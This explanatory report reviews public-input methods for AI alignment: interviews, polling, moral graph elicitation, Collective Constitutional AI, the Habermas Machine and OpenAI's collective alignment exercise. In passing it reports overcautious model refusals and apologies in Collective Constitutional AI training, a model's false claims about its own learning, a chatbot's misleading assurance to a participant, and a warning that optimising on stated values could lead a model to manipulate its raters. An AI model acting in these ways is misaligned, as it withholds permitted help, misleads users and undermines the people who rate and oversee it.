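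A chatbot's lack of social position can help or hinder an interview. Several people in Anthropic's study valued AI because it did not judge them, and they may tell a chatbot things they would keep from a person. Others may hold back because they want a listener who has been through something similar. Which effect is larger probably depends on the topic, and an experiment could measure it.

The people running a study can still examine their own assumptions, even if the interviewer can't. Readers need to see the interviewer's instructions to check those assumptions, but Cotter and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not disclose what prompts or hypotheses guided the follow-up questions. This is their most practical complaint and the easiest to resolve. Guven and colleagues published their interview guide and their system's instructions, so other researchers can look for leading questions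 or repeat the study.

The other objections matter more for some purposes than for others. A study of how bereaved people come to rely on a chatbot needs the kind of understanding that Cotter and colleagues describe, while finding out which uses of AI people mention most often requires less of it.

### Privacy

Claude asked participants not to share private information such as health details, but a good interview encourages people to talk about what matters to them. The participant in the published transcript described a period of stress and illness, and others talked about bereavement, disability and war. Anthropic removed identifying details before its researchers analysed the answers, and people checked the quotations before publication.

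Removing names may not protect someone whose story is unusual. Guven and colleagues withheld even basic information about individual students, because a combination of age, gender, region, course and degree level could nearly identify someone in such a small group. Common combinations are safer in a group of 81,000, but its size does little to protect someone who describes a rare illness and an unusual job. The Copenhagen team ran a model on its own computers, which keeps the conversations from an outside company but does not make unusual stories anonymous.

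Privacy can also conflict with accuracy. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic's terms allow it to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. That could help researchers compare people's answers with their actual use. But people who know about the comparison may be less willing to take part or speak freely, which would make the interviews less informative.

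### Weaknesses of the poll

Like PRISM's sliders, the poll's lists of hopes and harms left out people's reasons and conditions, along with anything the pollsters had not thought of. The poll began in November, before Anthropic invited Claude users to be interviewed, so the interviews could not have supplied items for those lists, but they could for later waves. For example, 11.7% of interviewees complained that AI was too restricted, while 10.8% complained that it was too agreeable or permissive. A later wave could ask every respondent about both complaints and so include people who hold these views but would not raise them unprompted.

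Anthropic's count of fears also doesn't show how strongly people feel. Someone who is "somewhat worried" about 15 harms counts 15 times, and each of those answers has the same weight as one from someone who is deeply worried about a single harm. For all but three of the harms, most people said they were not worried.

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviews 44 papers with public surveys about AI and reflects on a trial survey in six countries. It finds that the survey designs were prone to Western assumptions about ethics and social values, and that the papers were inconsistent in how openly they reported their methods. Anthropic is reasonably open about its poll's methods and gives the dates, quotas, weighting and margins of error. Western assumptions will matter more if Anthropic expands the series to other countries, as it plans to, because a list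 written for Americans may leave out what people there care about.

Online surveys also face the problem of respondents who let a chatbot answer for them. Guven and colleagues held their interviews on campus partly to avoid this. Even a small number of such answers can matter in a large poll. Suppose that 5% of responses came from chatbots and that 90% of those put curing diseases in the top three. To produce the overall 48%, only 45.8% of real people would have to choose it:

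0.95 × 45.8% + 0.05 × 90% ≈ 48%

The error would be 2.2 percentage points, more than three times the poll's margin of error, which covers only random sampling error. This estimate uses invented numbers, and an error of that size could not overturn the 12-point lead that curing diseases had over the second-ranked hope. Small differences between states or groups would be less reliable. Chatbots can also write open-ended answers, but that text can be checked for signs of a chatbot, while ticked boxes provide much less to check.

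### What a representative sample adds

The poll's great advantage is that it includes people who do not use AI, whom an interview inside a chatbot cannot reach. They may want something quite different from what users want. The first question about wishes in Anthropic's interviews was worded as if people wanted AI to do something for them. But for most of the 14 kinds of work task in the poll, a majority of Americans wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs. Even for research and data analysis, where people thought AI was most capable, nearly half wanted none.

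The poll also reached people who distrust the companies that make AI. Only 15% of Americans trusted those companies to decide how AI is developed and used. People with strong doubts about these companies seem especially unlikely to open an account with one and accept its invitation to be interviewed.

A sample of users is more misleading on some questions than on others. In the poll, about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. They were less worried than the public about every harm listed, so a survey of them alone would have understated the country's worry. But 74% of them wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, close to the 71% of the whole public who did. Researchers needed the representative sample to know which of these results applied to everyone.

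Closed questions can also test an interpretation on the whole sample. Only about a fifth of the people who worried about becoming mentally dependent on AI said that losing access to it tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. Anthropic concludes that dependency is mostly a fear about the future.

The interviews complicate that conclusion. Nearly half of the interviewees who feared losing the ability to think for themselves said they had already seen it happen. Teachers were especially likely to say this, presumably because they had seen it in their students. The poll asked only how people themselves would cope, so it could not measure fears that came from watching others.

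## The moral graph: asking for the values behind a preference

When Claude asked interviewees what saving time would make possible, some gave a reason they hadn't mentioned at first, such as wanting to be with their families. Some researchers think developers should collect such reasons systematically and align AI systems with people's values instead of their preferences. In one method, moral graph elicitation, a chatbot interviews people about a hard case and writes down what they consider important in it. Other people then judge which of these values are wiser.

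### Why preferences may be the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats human values as preferences and has AI systems satisfy them. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking records the result of someone's thinking but not the thinking itself. The two users who rated concise answers at 80 had different reasons, and a system that lacks people's reasons is unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways they would endorse.

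Preferences may also be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without considering them equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a standard test for such cases. If the move came with a small grant, someone who had considered the options equal should now prefer to move. If the person still has no preference, they did not consider the options equal, and their preferences are incomplete.

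A standard reward model can't represent a gap, because the Bradley–Terry model treats options that people choose equally often as equally good. Under that model, improving one of two such options by 0.5 on the reward scale should raise the share of people choosing it from 50% to 62%. People with a gap might keep picking at random, and the share would stay near 50%.

A list of preferences doesn't show which ones deserve weight. Expected utility theory requires a person's preferences to be consistent and explains how to act on them, but it puts no limits on what the person wants. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone may put their career ahead of their relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and the ranking is the same in both cases.

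### The case for keeping preferences

A defender of preferences can reply that choices are at least observable. As Wang explains, economists who study revealed preferences treat utility only as numbers that rank a person's options, not as a measure of any inner sensation. Researchers then don't have to judge whether the person's reasons are good, which protects people whose tastes differ from the researchers' own. A method that looks for the value behind a choice gives its designers some power to judge those reasons.

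This reply deals fairly well with gaps in a person's preferences. A form could record them by offering "I can't choose" as an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend representations that allow gaps, such as giving each option a range of values instead of a single number. Gaps are therefore an objection to single reward scores more than to preferences in general.

The reply is weaker on observability, because developers observe a click and have to infer the preference. Economists have proposed corrections, such as ignoring choices made under addiction or correcting preferences for bias. Edelman and colleagues object that someone still has to decide what counts as addiction or bias. They are right, but the objection also applies to their own approach, since someone has to decide which of a person's reasons count as values. Still, a person can read a written value and disagree with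 it, which is hard to do with a number inside a reward model.

### From an interview to a graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a choice and considers part of living well. Someone picking a restaurant for a meal with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because the restaurant being open is a means to having the meal. This definition is narrower than one that counts any standard for judging options as a value.

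Their method has five steps:

1. **Interview:** a participant reads a difficult message to ChatGPT and says what the reply should take into account. GPT-4 then asks about similar choices in the participant's life, the good that a rule is there to protect, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.
2. **Card:** GPT-4 writes a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for changes.
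3. **Merging:** software looks for existing cards with similar lists, and a language model decides whether any of them expresses the same value. If one does, it replaces the new card.
4. **Comparison:** GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. **Graph:** if a majority say yes, an arrow goes from the old value to the wiser one, with a label for the context, such as advising someone in distress.

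In the moral graph, one value counts as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first may clarify what was important about the second, or balance it against further concerns.

Cards can separate meanings that a single word would combine. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards for honesty. One is about matching claims to the evidence, another about avoiding misunderstandings, and a third about speaking in a way that feels authentic. PRISM's slider for factuality did not capture differences of this kind.

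### A graph with three values

One message in the trial came from a parent whose ten-year-old son refused to do his homework. Participants produced cards about instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. They agreed that, when it came to motivation, moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom, because both are meant to give a sense of achievement and curiosity does so more effectively. They saw no such relation between curiosity and the family environment, so the graph has no arrow between those two cards.

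Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning value in each context with PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly. A common version of the formula is:

score = 0.15 + 0.85 × sum of (score of each less wise value / number of arrows leaving it)

The table applies this formula to the three values, first with the one arrow participants agreed on and then with an invented second arrow from curiosity to the family environment.

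| Value | Score with one arrow | Score with the invented second arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Instilling discipline | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Igniting curiosity | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Healthy family environment | 0.15 | 0.39 |

If one arrow runs from discipline to curiosity and another from curiosity to the family environment, PageRank puts the family environment first, even though nobody has compared it directly with discipline. Counting incoming arrows would tie it with curiosity, since each has one. PageRank can therefore find a value that people reach in several steps. But it assumes that if the family environment is wiser than curiosity, and curiosity is wiser than discipline, then the family environment is also wiser than discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more research.

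The column with one arrow shows a different problem. If the algorithm scores all three values in the same context, it puts curiosity above the family environment, even though participants did not consider either one wiser. PageRank gives every value a number, so it ranks even the pairs that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to leave unranked. Developers could avoid this by ranking two values only if a path of arrows connects them.

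To get guidance from the graph, a language model describes the context of a conversation, finds the closest context in the graph and retrieves its winning card. Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrated this by prompting GPT-4 to advise a parent whose child did not want to take Ritalin. One of the researchers played the parent, so the conversation illustrates the idea but does not test it.

### The trial with 500 Americans

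With support from an OpenAI programme, Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people recruited through Prolific to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three messages to ChatGPT: the homework message, one from a Christian girl considering an abortion who asked what to do, or one asking what weapons rioters had used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

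Half the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. After merging, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained only one small cycle, a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the one before.

| Participants' response | Share |
|---|---|
| The merged card represented them well | 95% |
| They felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Their value ended up in a fair position | 89% |
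| They gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| They learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

For comparison, two other samples of 300 Americans used Polis, a platform where people write statements and vote on each other's. One sample suggested general rules for a chatbot, as members of the public had earlier done on Polis for Collective Constitutional AI, and the other discussed the message about abortion. Moral graph elicitation scored higher than Polis on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy.

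### What the trial establishes

The Polis group that discussed abortion is the fairer comparison, but it differed from the main trial in more than format. People in the main trial talked with a chatbot that asked about their lives and thanked them for their answers, while people on Polis voted on strangers' statements. The personal attention alone could have made the chatbot group more satisfied. The trial did not include a group that rated pairs of answers, as in RLHF.

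The 89% figure for fairness is also hard to interpret, because descriptions of it differ. The paper's abstract says participants thought the final graph was fair. The results section says they saw their own value next to one that others considered wiser and one considered less wise, and judged whether its position was fair. An appendix describes the figure as the share of people with a less wise value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. Edelman and colleagues later describe it as agreement that both the process and the output were fair. The account in the results section is the most specific, and if it is correct, participants approved the position of their own value relative to two others, rather than the whole graph of 85 values.

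All these figures are survey results. People may say a card represents them out of politeness, or because the card is flattering and vague enough to suit almost anyone. Researchers could check this by showing people a stranger's card about the same message. If 80% said it represented them, the 95% for merged cards would mean little. Researchers could also interview people again a month later to see whether each person gets the same card, or test whether a person's card predicts which replies that person will choose. The trial included none of these checks.

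The study did test whether values apply beyond the message that produced them. Participants saw cards from all three messages and selected those that would be wise to apply to their own message. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own message and 38.3% of those from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. But if a card suits a question about homework as well as one about abortion, it may be too general to guide either answer, which would undermine their claim that cards are fine-grained. The software also picked cards to show that resembled the participant's own, which made similar rates more likely.

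Each arrow rested on few judgements. Each participant judged three stories, so 500 people could make at most 1,500 judgements. That is at most 15 on average for each of 100 arrows, and fewer if some stories failed to produce an arrow. A narrow majority of 15 people would be very weak evidence of what Americans consider wise.

### Whether the chatbot writes the value it claims to find

A transcript in the paper shows the benefit and the main danger of the interview. The participant first wrote that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. After two follow-up questions, they described thinking they were pregnant in college. They said they would have had an abortion then, but changed their mind as their faith matured. A closed question would have missed this experience, which could help a chatbot talk to someone in the same position.

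GPT-4 then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it only for Christian users, because encouraging people to follow other religions would violate the participant's own faith. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to the participant and would not guide conversations with all users. The participant objected again, then agreed to the card "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked them for submitting their value, but the transcript shows no revised card.

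The chatbot's assurance was misleading. According to *OpenAI x DFT Early Results*, an early report on the project, the goal was a single model that would work across ideological groups and cultures. The belief that other religions are false seems central to what this person cares about, and the card contradicts it. Klingefjord and colleagues still present the conversation as a success because it got beyond an ideological slogan. One transcript can't show how often cards contradict what participants care about, but independent readers could find out by comparing a sample of cards with what participants had written.

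GPT-4 may also influence the comparisons, because its instructions were to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. In the story about discipline, the parent learns that curiosity can be a more powerful source of personal growth. Participants who say yes may simply be accepting a persuasive argument. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing half the participants a story in which a parent moves from curiosity to discipline.

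This concern remains even though the graph has almost no cycles. If GPT-4 consistently makes the same kinds of values look wise, participants who trust its stories will produce a consistent graph, regardless of what they would have thought on their own.

### Merging and disagreement

If 97% of 500 participants produced a card, merging reduced about 485 cards to 85, or nearly six people per card on average. The merging rule is strict: two cards count as the same only if people following them would attend to exactly the same things. But a language model applies the rule, and it could easily merge "help users follow their faith" with "help Christians follow their faith". According to an appendix, participants whose card matched an existing one saw the existing card without first seeing their own, which would make it harder for them to notice what was missing.

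Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts between values are illusory because people are repeating slogans or thinking of different contexts. When they can't reconcile two values, which happens about 4% of the time, they leave the comparison out. Leaving it out may be reasonable for some advice, since people who disagree about abortion may still agree that a frightened girl should talk to someone she trusts. But that agreement doesn't settle whether a chatbot should tell her where to get an abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method can't resolve questions where one side has to lose, and suggest using separate models or a vote instead.

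### Whether "wiser" favours the articulate

The definition of wisdom gives an advantage to values that balance several concerns, so someone who believes in a simple rule may lose to someone who can explain the exceptions. People who can easily describe their own thinking also give the chatbot more material. GPT-4 writes all the cards and stories, so a participant's writing ability matters less than it would in a debate, but the model has more influence over which values sound wise.

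Klingefjord and colleagues offer some evidence that the method ranks values higher when they come from people with relevant experience. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them. As more judgements came in, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a count of direct votes.

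This is one value from one case, and the 60 conversations produced 20 values. The researchers would need to follow all 20 to show that the method favours experience in general. Experience also doesn't make people agree, since the participant who wrote that abortion was murder had considered having one and would count as an expert by the same standard.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues develop the idea into "thick models of value", of which the moral graph is one example. These structured descriptions specify what can count as a value and how values relate to each other, but not which values people should hold. Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say.

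They contrast thick models with preferences and with written principles such as "be helpful". If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a chatbot could follow that principle by giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. A thick model would also describe how helpfulness relates to learning and integrity, which would give the chatbot a basis for choosing.

Cards are still text, and a language model has to interpret phrases such as "a sense of achievement". A commenter on the forum post *New paper on aligning AI with human values* argued that the format of the values mainly determines where readable human deliberation ends and the model's own common sense takes over. The same commenter warned that heavily optimising a model to score well on stated values would give it an incentive to manipulate the people rating it, as with other kinds of human feedback. Cards let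 people inspect more of the reasoning, but they don't remove either problem.

Edelman and colleagues also want institutions to use thick models. A person's wish for connection can become engagement on a social media platform and then revenue for its owner, and the original wish gets lost. They propose, among other things, an intermediary that would negotiate for many users at once and pay an AI company according to how much those users benefit by their own standards. They acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. They also leave open whether moral graph elicitation would work with larger and more diverse populations.

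### Attempts to train a model

Klingefjord and colleagues explained how developers could train a model on their graph. People or a language model would rate replies by how well each followed the winning card for the context, and developers would train the model on those ratings, as in RLHF. The researchers did not do this with their own graph, but they said they had started to fine-tune a model on a new, larger one.

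The Meaning Alignment Institute, the non-profit behind the method, has since released *WiseLLama-8B*, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The institute trained it on synthetic conversations about value-laden questions, using an explicit representation of values. Its project list, *Research Applications*, describes a plan to fine-tune an open-source model on a large synthetic moral graph. The values in the training data therefore seem to have come from a language model rather than from interviews with the public.

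No one appears to have published a test of a model trained on a moral graph elicited from people. Researchers could run one by asking users to compare that model's replies with those of a model trained on ordinary ratings, without telling them which is which. They could also ask the people who supplied the values, especially those whose own value was ranked below another, whether they endorse the replies.

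## Collective Constitutional AI: having the public write and vote on rules

Moral graph elicitation uses a chatbot to put people's values into words, but people can also write the rules themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The two organisations then trained a model on the rules that won enough support. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI* as, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

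The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model to follow a list of written principles, called a constitution. The model produces two replies to a prompt, and a second model picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training then rewards replies like those picked. The procedure resembles RLHF, except that a model applying written principles replaces some of the human annotators. Members of the public can therefore influence training by changing a sentence, without rating thousands of replies.

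### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. Each had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, many people submitted confused or off-topic statements.

The sample probably leaned towards people already interested in AI, and it excluded many of the non-users whom a national poll can reach. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but someone could have heard of ChatGPT and still failed both questions.

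Participants used Polis, a platform that governments and others have used to find out what large groups think. They saw short statements and chose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" for each. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements, which other participants then voted on. Participants cast 38,252 votes in total.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Statements submitted | 1,127 |
| Statements left after moderation | 275 |
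| Distinct ideas selected | 95 |
| Principles in the finished constitution | 75 |

The researchers chose the number 95 to match their count of the ideas in the constitution Anthropic already used for Claude, which they call the Standard constitution, because they weren't sure training would work with a very different text. The number did not depend on the votes, so if the public had strongly agreed on 150 ideas, the researchers would still have left out 55 of them.

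### Why support across groups can change the winner

Polis grouped participants by their votes. The software placed people who voted alike close together on a map and then divided the map into clusters, which produced two groups. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by a measure called group-aware consensus:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

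Suppose 800 people are in group A and 200 are in group B, and they vote on two rules.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone agrees | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 98% | 50% | 88.4% | 0.49 |
| Second rule | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The first rule has more supporters overall, so it would win an ordinary vote. The second wins on group-aware consensus because half of group B doesn't accept the first. Only the second rule would have passed in the experiment, where the lowest score that earned a place was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% support in each group.

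This protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough for the software to identify them as a group. People who rely on a screen reader, for example, might be spread across both groups, and their objections would barely lower either percentage.

The scores are also imprecise. If the votes had been spread evenly over the 275 statements, each would have received about 139 votes, or about 70 from each of two equal-sized groups. The score of a statement with 85% support in both groups would then have a margin of error of about 0.10. The median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off, so chance probably decided many of the close cases.

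Some statements didn't make it into the constitution because the groups disagreed about them. One was that AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Leaving both out avoids imposing one group's view on the other, but it also means the public's rules give the model no guidance on requests where the common good and individual liberty conflict.

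### How the public's model compared with the standard one

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the Standard one, keeping the rest of the training the same. Both models were the size of Claude Instant 1.2, a smaller model that Anthropic released in 2023, and are now several generations old.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
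| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The Elo ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the better reply. A gap of 22 points means the higher-rated model wins about 53% of the time, so raters found the two models much alike. The paper calls this gap only just significant, and it is inconsistent about the direction, since the text describes the scores as harmlessness and the table labels them harmfulness. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a shorter account from 2023, reports no significant difference.

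The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested for it with questions that leave out information, which a biased model fills in with stereotypes. The Public model was less biased in all nine categories, including race, gender and disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the especially large drop in disability bias. Another possible reason is that several of the public's principles favour impartiality and admitting uncertainty, and the right answer to an incomplete question is often that there isn't enough information to tell.

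The result doesn't show that rules from the public reduce bias in general, because Anthropic trained only one model on each constitution and calls the difference small. Training a few more models on reworded versions of both constitutions would show how much the scores vary when the ideas stay the same.

One test compares a model's answers with Americans' answers to opinion polls. The Public model scored two to three percentage points lower than the other model on similarity to every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives. Recruiting a representative sample to write the rules did not produce a model with representative opinions, though a model that follows a rule to be impartial probably shouldn't have them.

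None of these tests measured whether the models followed their constitutions. Two of the researchers looked for signs that they did by writing prompts designed to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained that it was real, while the Standard model answered that it had no view. The rules probably affected some replies, but these examples can't show how many because the researchers chose prompts likely to produce contrasts.

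### Where the researchers' choices entered

The researchers supplied 21 seed statements so that the first voters would have something to vote on, and seven of these drew on the Standard constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably did not make a material difference, because most participants would have seen mainly statements from other participants.

Nine of the 21 seeds appear in the finished constitution, either alone or merged with similar statements. Slightly under half of all statements cleared the cut-off, which is a similar rate, so voters don't seem to have favoured the seeds. But five of the nine came from Anthropic's own principles. One of the five is that the AI should respect "the human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment ...". Anthropic later gave it as an example of a public principle that resembles its own, although the researchers had supplied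 the sentence and the public had only voted for it.

The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the submitted statements, using criteria agreed in advance, and removed about three-quarters of them. It took out duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks, along with requests that a constitution could not carry out, such as a rule that AI should report illegal activity. It also removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with a criminal record. These decisions make sense if the only goal is to write training principles, but they prevented the public from using the process to say who should have access to AI or what companies should build.

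The researchers then merged similar statements. The Standard constitution repeats ideas, with "harmless" appearing six times, but the public's version mostly states each idea once. Anthropic's team debated this and acknowledged that keeping duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better. A principle that barely passed also counted as much as one that nearly everyone supported.

Finally, the researchers reworded the statements to suit the training method. "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity" became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to provide information without high confidence". The original statement forbids guessing, but the new version only compares two responses, so a guess is still chosen when both are guesses.

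The models' behavior depended on how Anthropic weighted the training data as well as on the constitution. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data. Participants did not vote on that weight, though it may have affected users more than many of the 75 principles did.

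### What a one-sentence rule leaves out

Letting people write the statements means they can raise preferences that closed questions leave out. Participants asked for AI that is accessible to people with disabilities, a request that had no close match in the Standard constitution. Anthropic would have missed this if it had only asked people to rate its existing principles.

Like a slider, though, a vote on a short statement doesn't record people's reasons and can hide differences in what they mean. Under one principle, the model should choose the "least scary" response. When the researchers requested a very scary story about death, the Public model refused, while the Standard model wrote one. Some people who supported the rule may have wanted AI not to frighten or threaten them, but been happy for it to write a horror story.

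Another principle, probably meant to make the model improve, favours responses that show learning from mistakes. Training on it instead led the Public model to say that it was improving. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed that more data made it smarter. The Standard model said, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training.

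Participants voted without seeing any examples of model behaviour, so they could not anticipate these results. Huang and colleagues list showing examples as a possible improvement. Participants also did not say which rule should take priority when two conflict. One principle favours going along with the conversation "without filter", while others discourage helping with unlawful acts. The researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts.

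The high level of agreement is therefore less encouraging than it looks. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides", but hardly anyone objects to a chatbot being reliable. In PRISM, people who asked for truthfulness wanted different things when they explained what they meant. A vote on "The AI should tell the truth" would have counted them all as agreeing.

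### The Habermas Machine: drafting a statement for the group

Polis can only choose among statements that someone has already written. Another option is to write a new statement that takes account of people's objections. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested this with a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. In their experiments, 5,734 people in the UK discussed policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

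The participants, usually in groups of five, went through these steps for each question:

1. Each person privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and usually their reasons.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system selected the drafts with the best predicted support.
3. The group ranked the selected drafts, and each person wrote a criticism of the winner.
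4. The system drafted revised statements using the criticisms, and the group ranked those.
5. Each person chose between the original winner and the revised one.

People preferred the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms and then ranked statements that the system had drafted with or without those criticisms. Groups still gave higher rankings to the statements drafted with the criticisms. This is good evidence that the criticisms contained information that was missing from the first round.

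In a separate test with 75 groups, one member of each group acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

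After group members used the system, their positions on the question moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions directly. Support for the majority's position also increased. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in the AI caused these shifts. Even so, the final positions are partly a product of the process, so a developer who wants to know what people thought beforehand should use the opinions from the first step.

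The group statements averaged about 126 words, long enough to include a condition such as "unless the user asks for it". A group could use such conditions to settle some of the disputes that a vote on Polis leaves out. However, Tessler and colleagues tested the process on public policy rather than rules for chatbots, and a developer would still have to combine the statements of many small groups. Participants also have little contact with each other because they write in private. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

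### OpenAI: judging answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that started from examples. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, each saw five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best answer. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their ranking. They could write the explanations in their own language but had to be able to read English.

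OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other. It also measures agreement with GPT-5's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The model might have matched people's rankings nearly as well without the Spec. Having it rank the answers again without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the written rules.

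People could judge a real answer to a political request without imagining what a rule would do, which avoids the "least scary" problem. But the rule then had to be inferred from those judgments. In one approach, an AI model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. Only the researcher noticed that people would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent.

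OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Participants also judged each answer on its own, so someone who approved of a persuasive political message may not have considered what would happen if a campaign sent out millions of them.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rules on political content for a broad audience, declined to allow political content tailored to particular groups, and put off a decision on erotica. OpenAI said the changes would appear in the next version of the Spec. Its account includes no measurements of a deployed model's behavior before and after the changes.

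### Whether public input binds a developer

None of these exercises required a developer to act on the results. Anthropic could use all, some or none of the public's 75 principles in its products. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-priority rules in the Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a "public feedback" mechanism, which is fair because the company can decline the advice.

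A developer can have good reasons to reject a result the public chose. It may have evidence of large-scale manipulation that a thousand people ranking chatbot answers can't see, and a majority could support a rule that harms other people. But when the company also chooses the participants, the prompts and the method of analysis, outsiders have little way to tell whether a rejection is justified or just convenient. A developer could reduce this problem by announcing beforehand which decisions the public will make and publishing a reason for every result it rejects.

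In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains its reasoning to Claude. VICE's *Claude's Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that staff wrote it, mainly the philosopher Amanda Askell. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic does not present it as a constitution "flowing from the governed", according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

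Shany (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, points out that the new text never uses the term "human rights", although it covers related ideas such as privacy and equal treatment. Participants in 2023 had voted for a principle that names human rights. The omission may make little difference to Claude's behaviour, but it shows how freely a company can rewrite a constitution after the public has voted.

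There is no sign so far that a public exercise in 2026 has changed a deployed model. The most detailed plan for getting companies to act on the public's choice is in Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions. Companies would have to train a model on one of the three to win certain federal contracts, but those that didn't seek these contracts could ignore the council.

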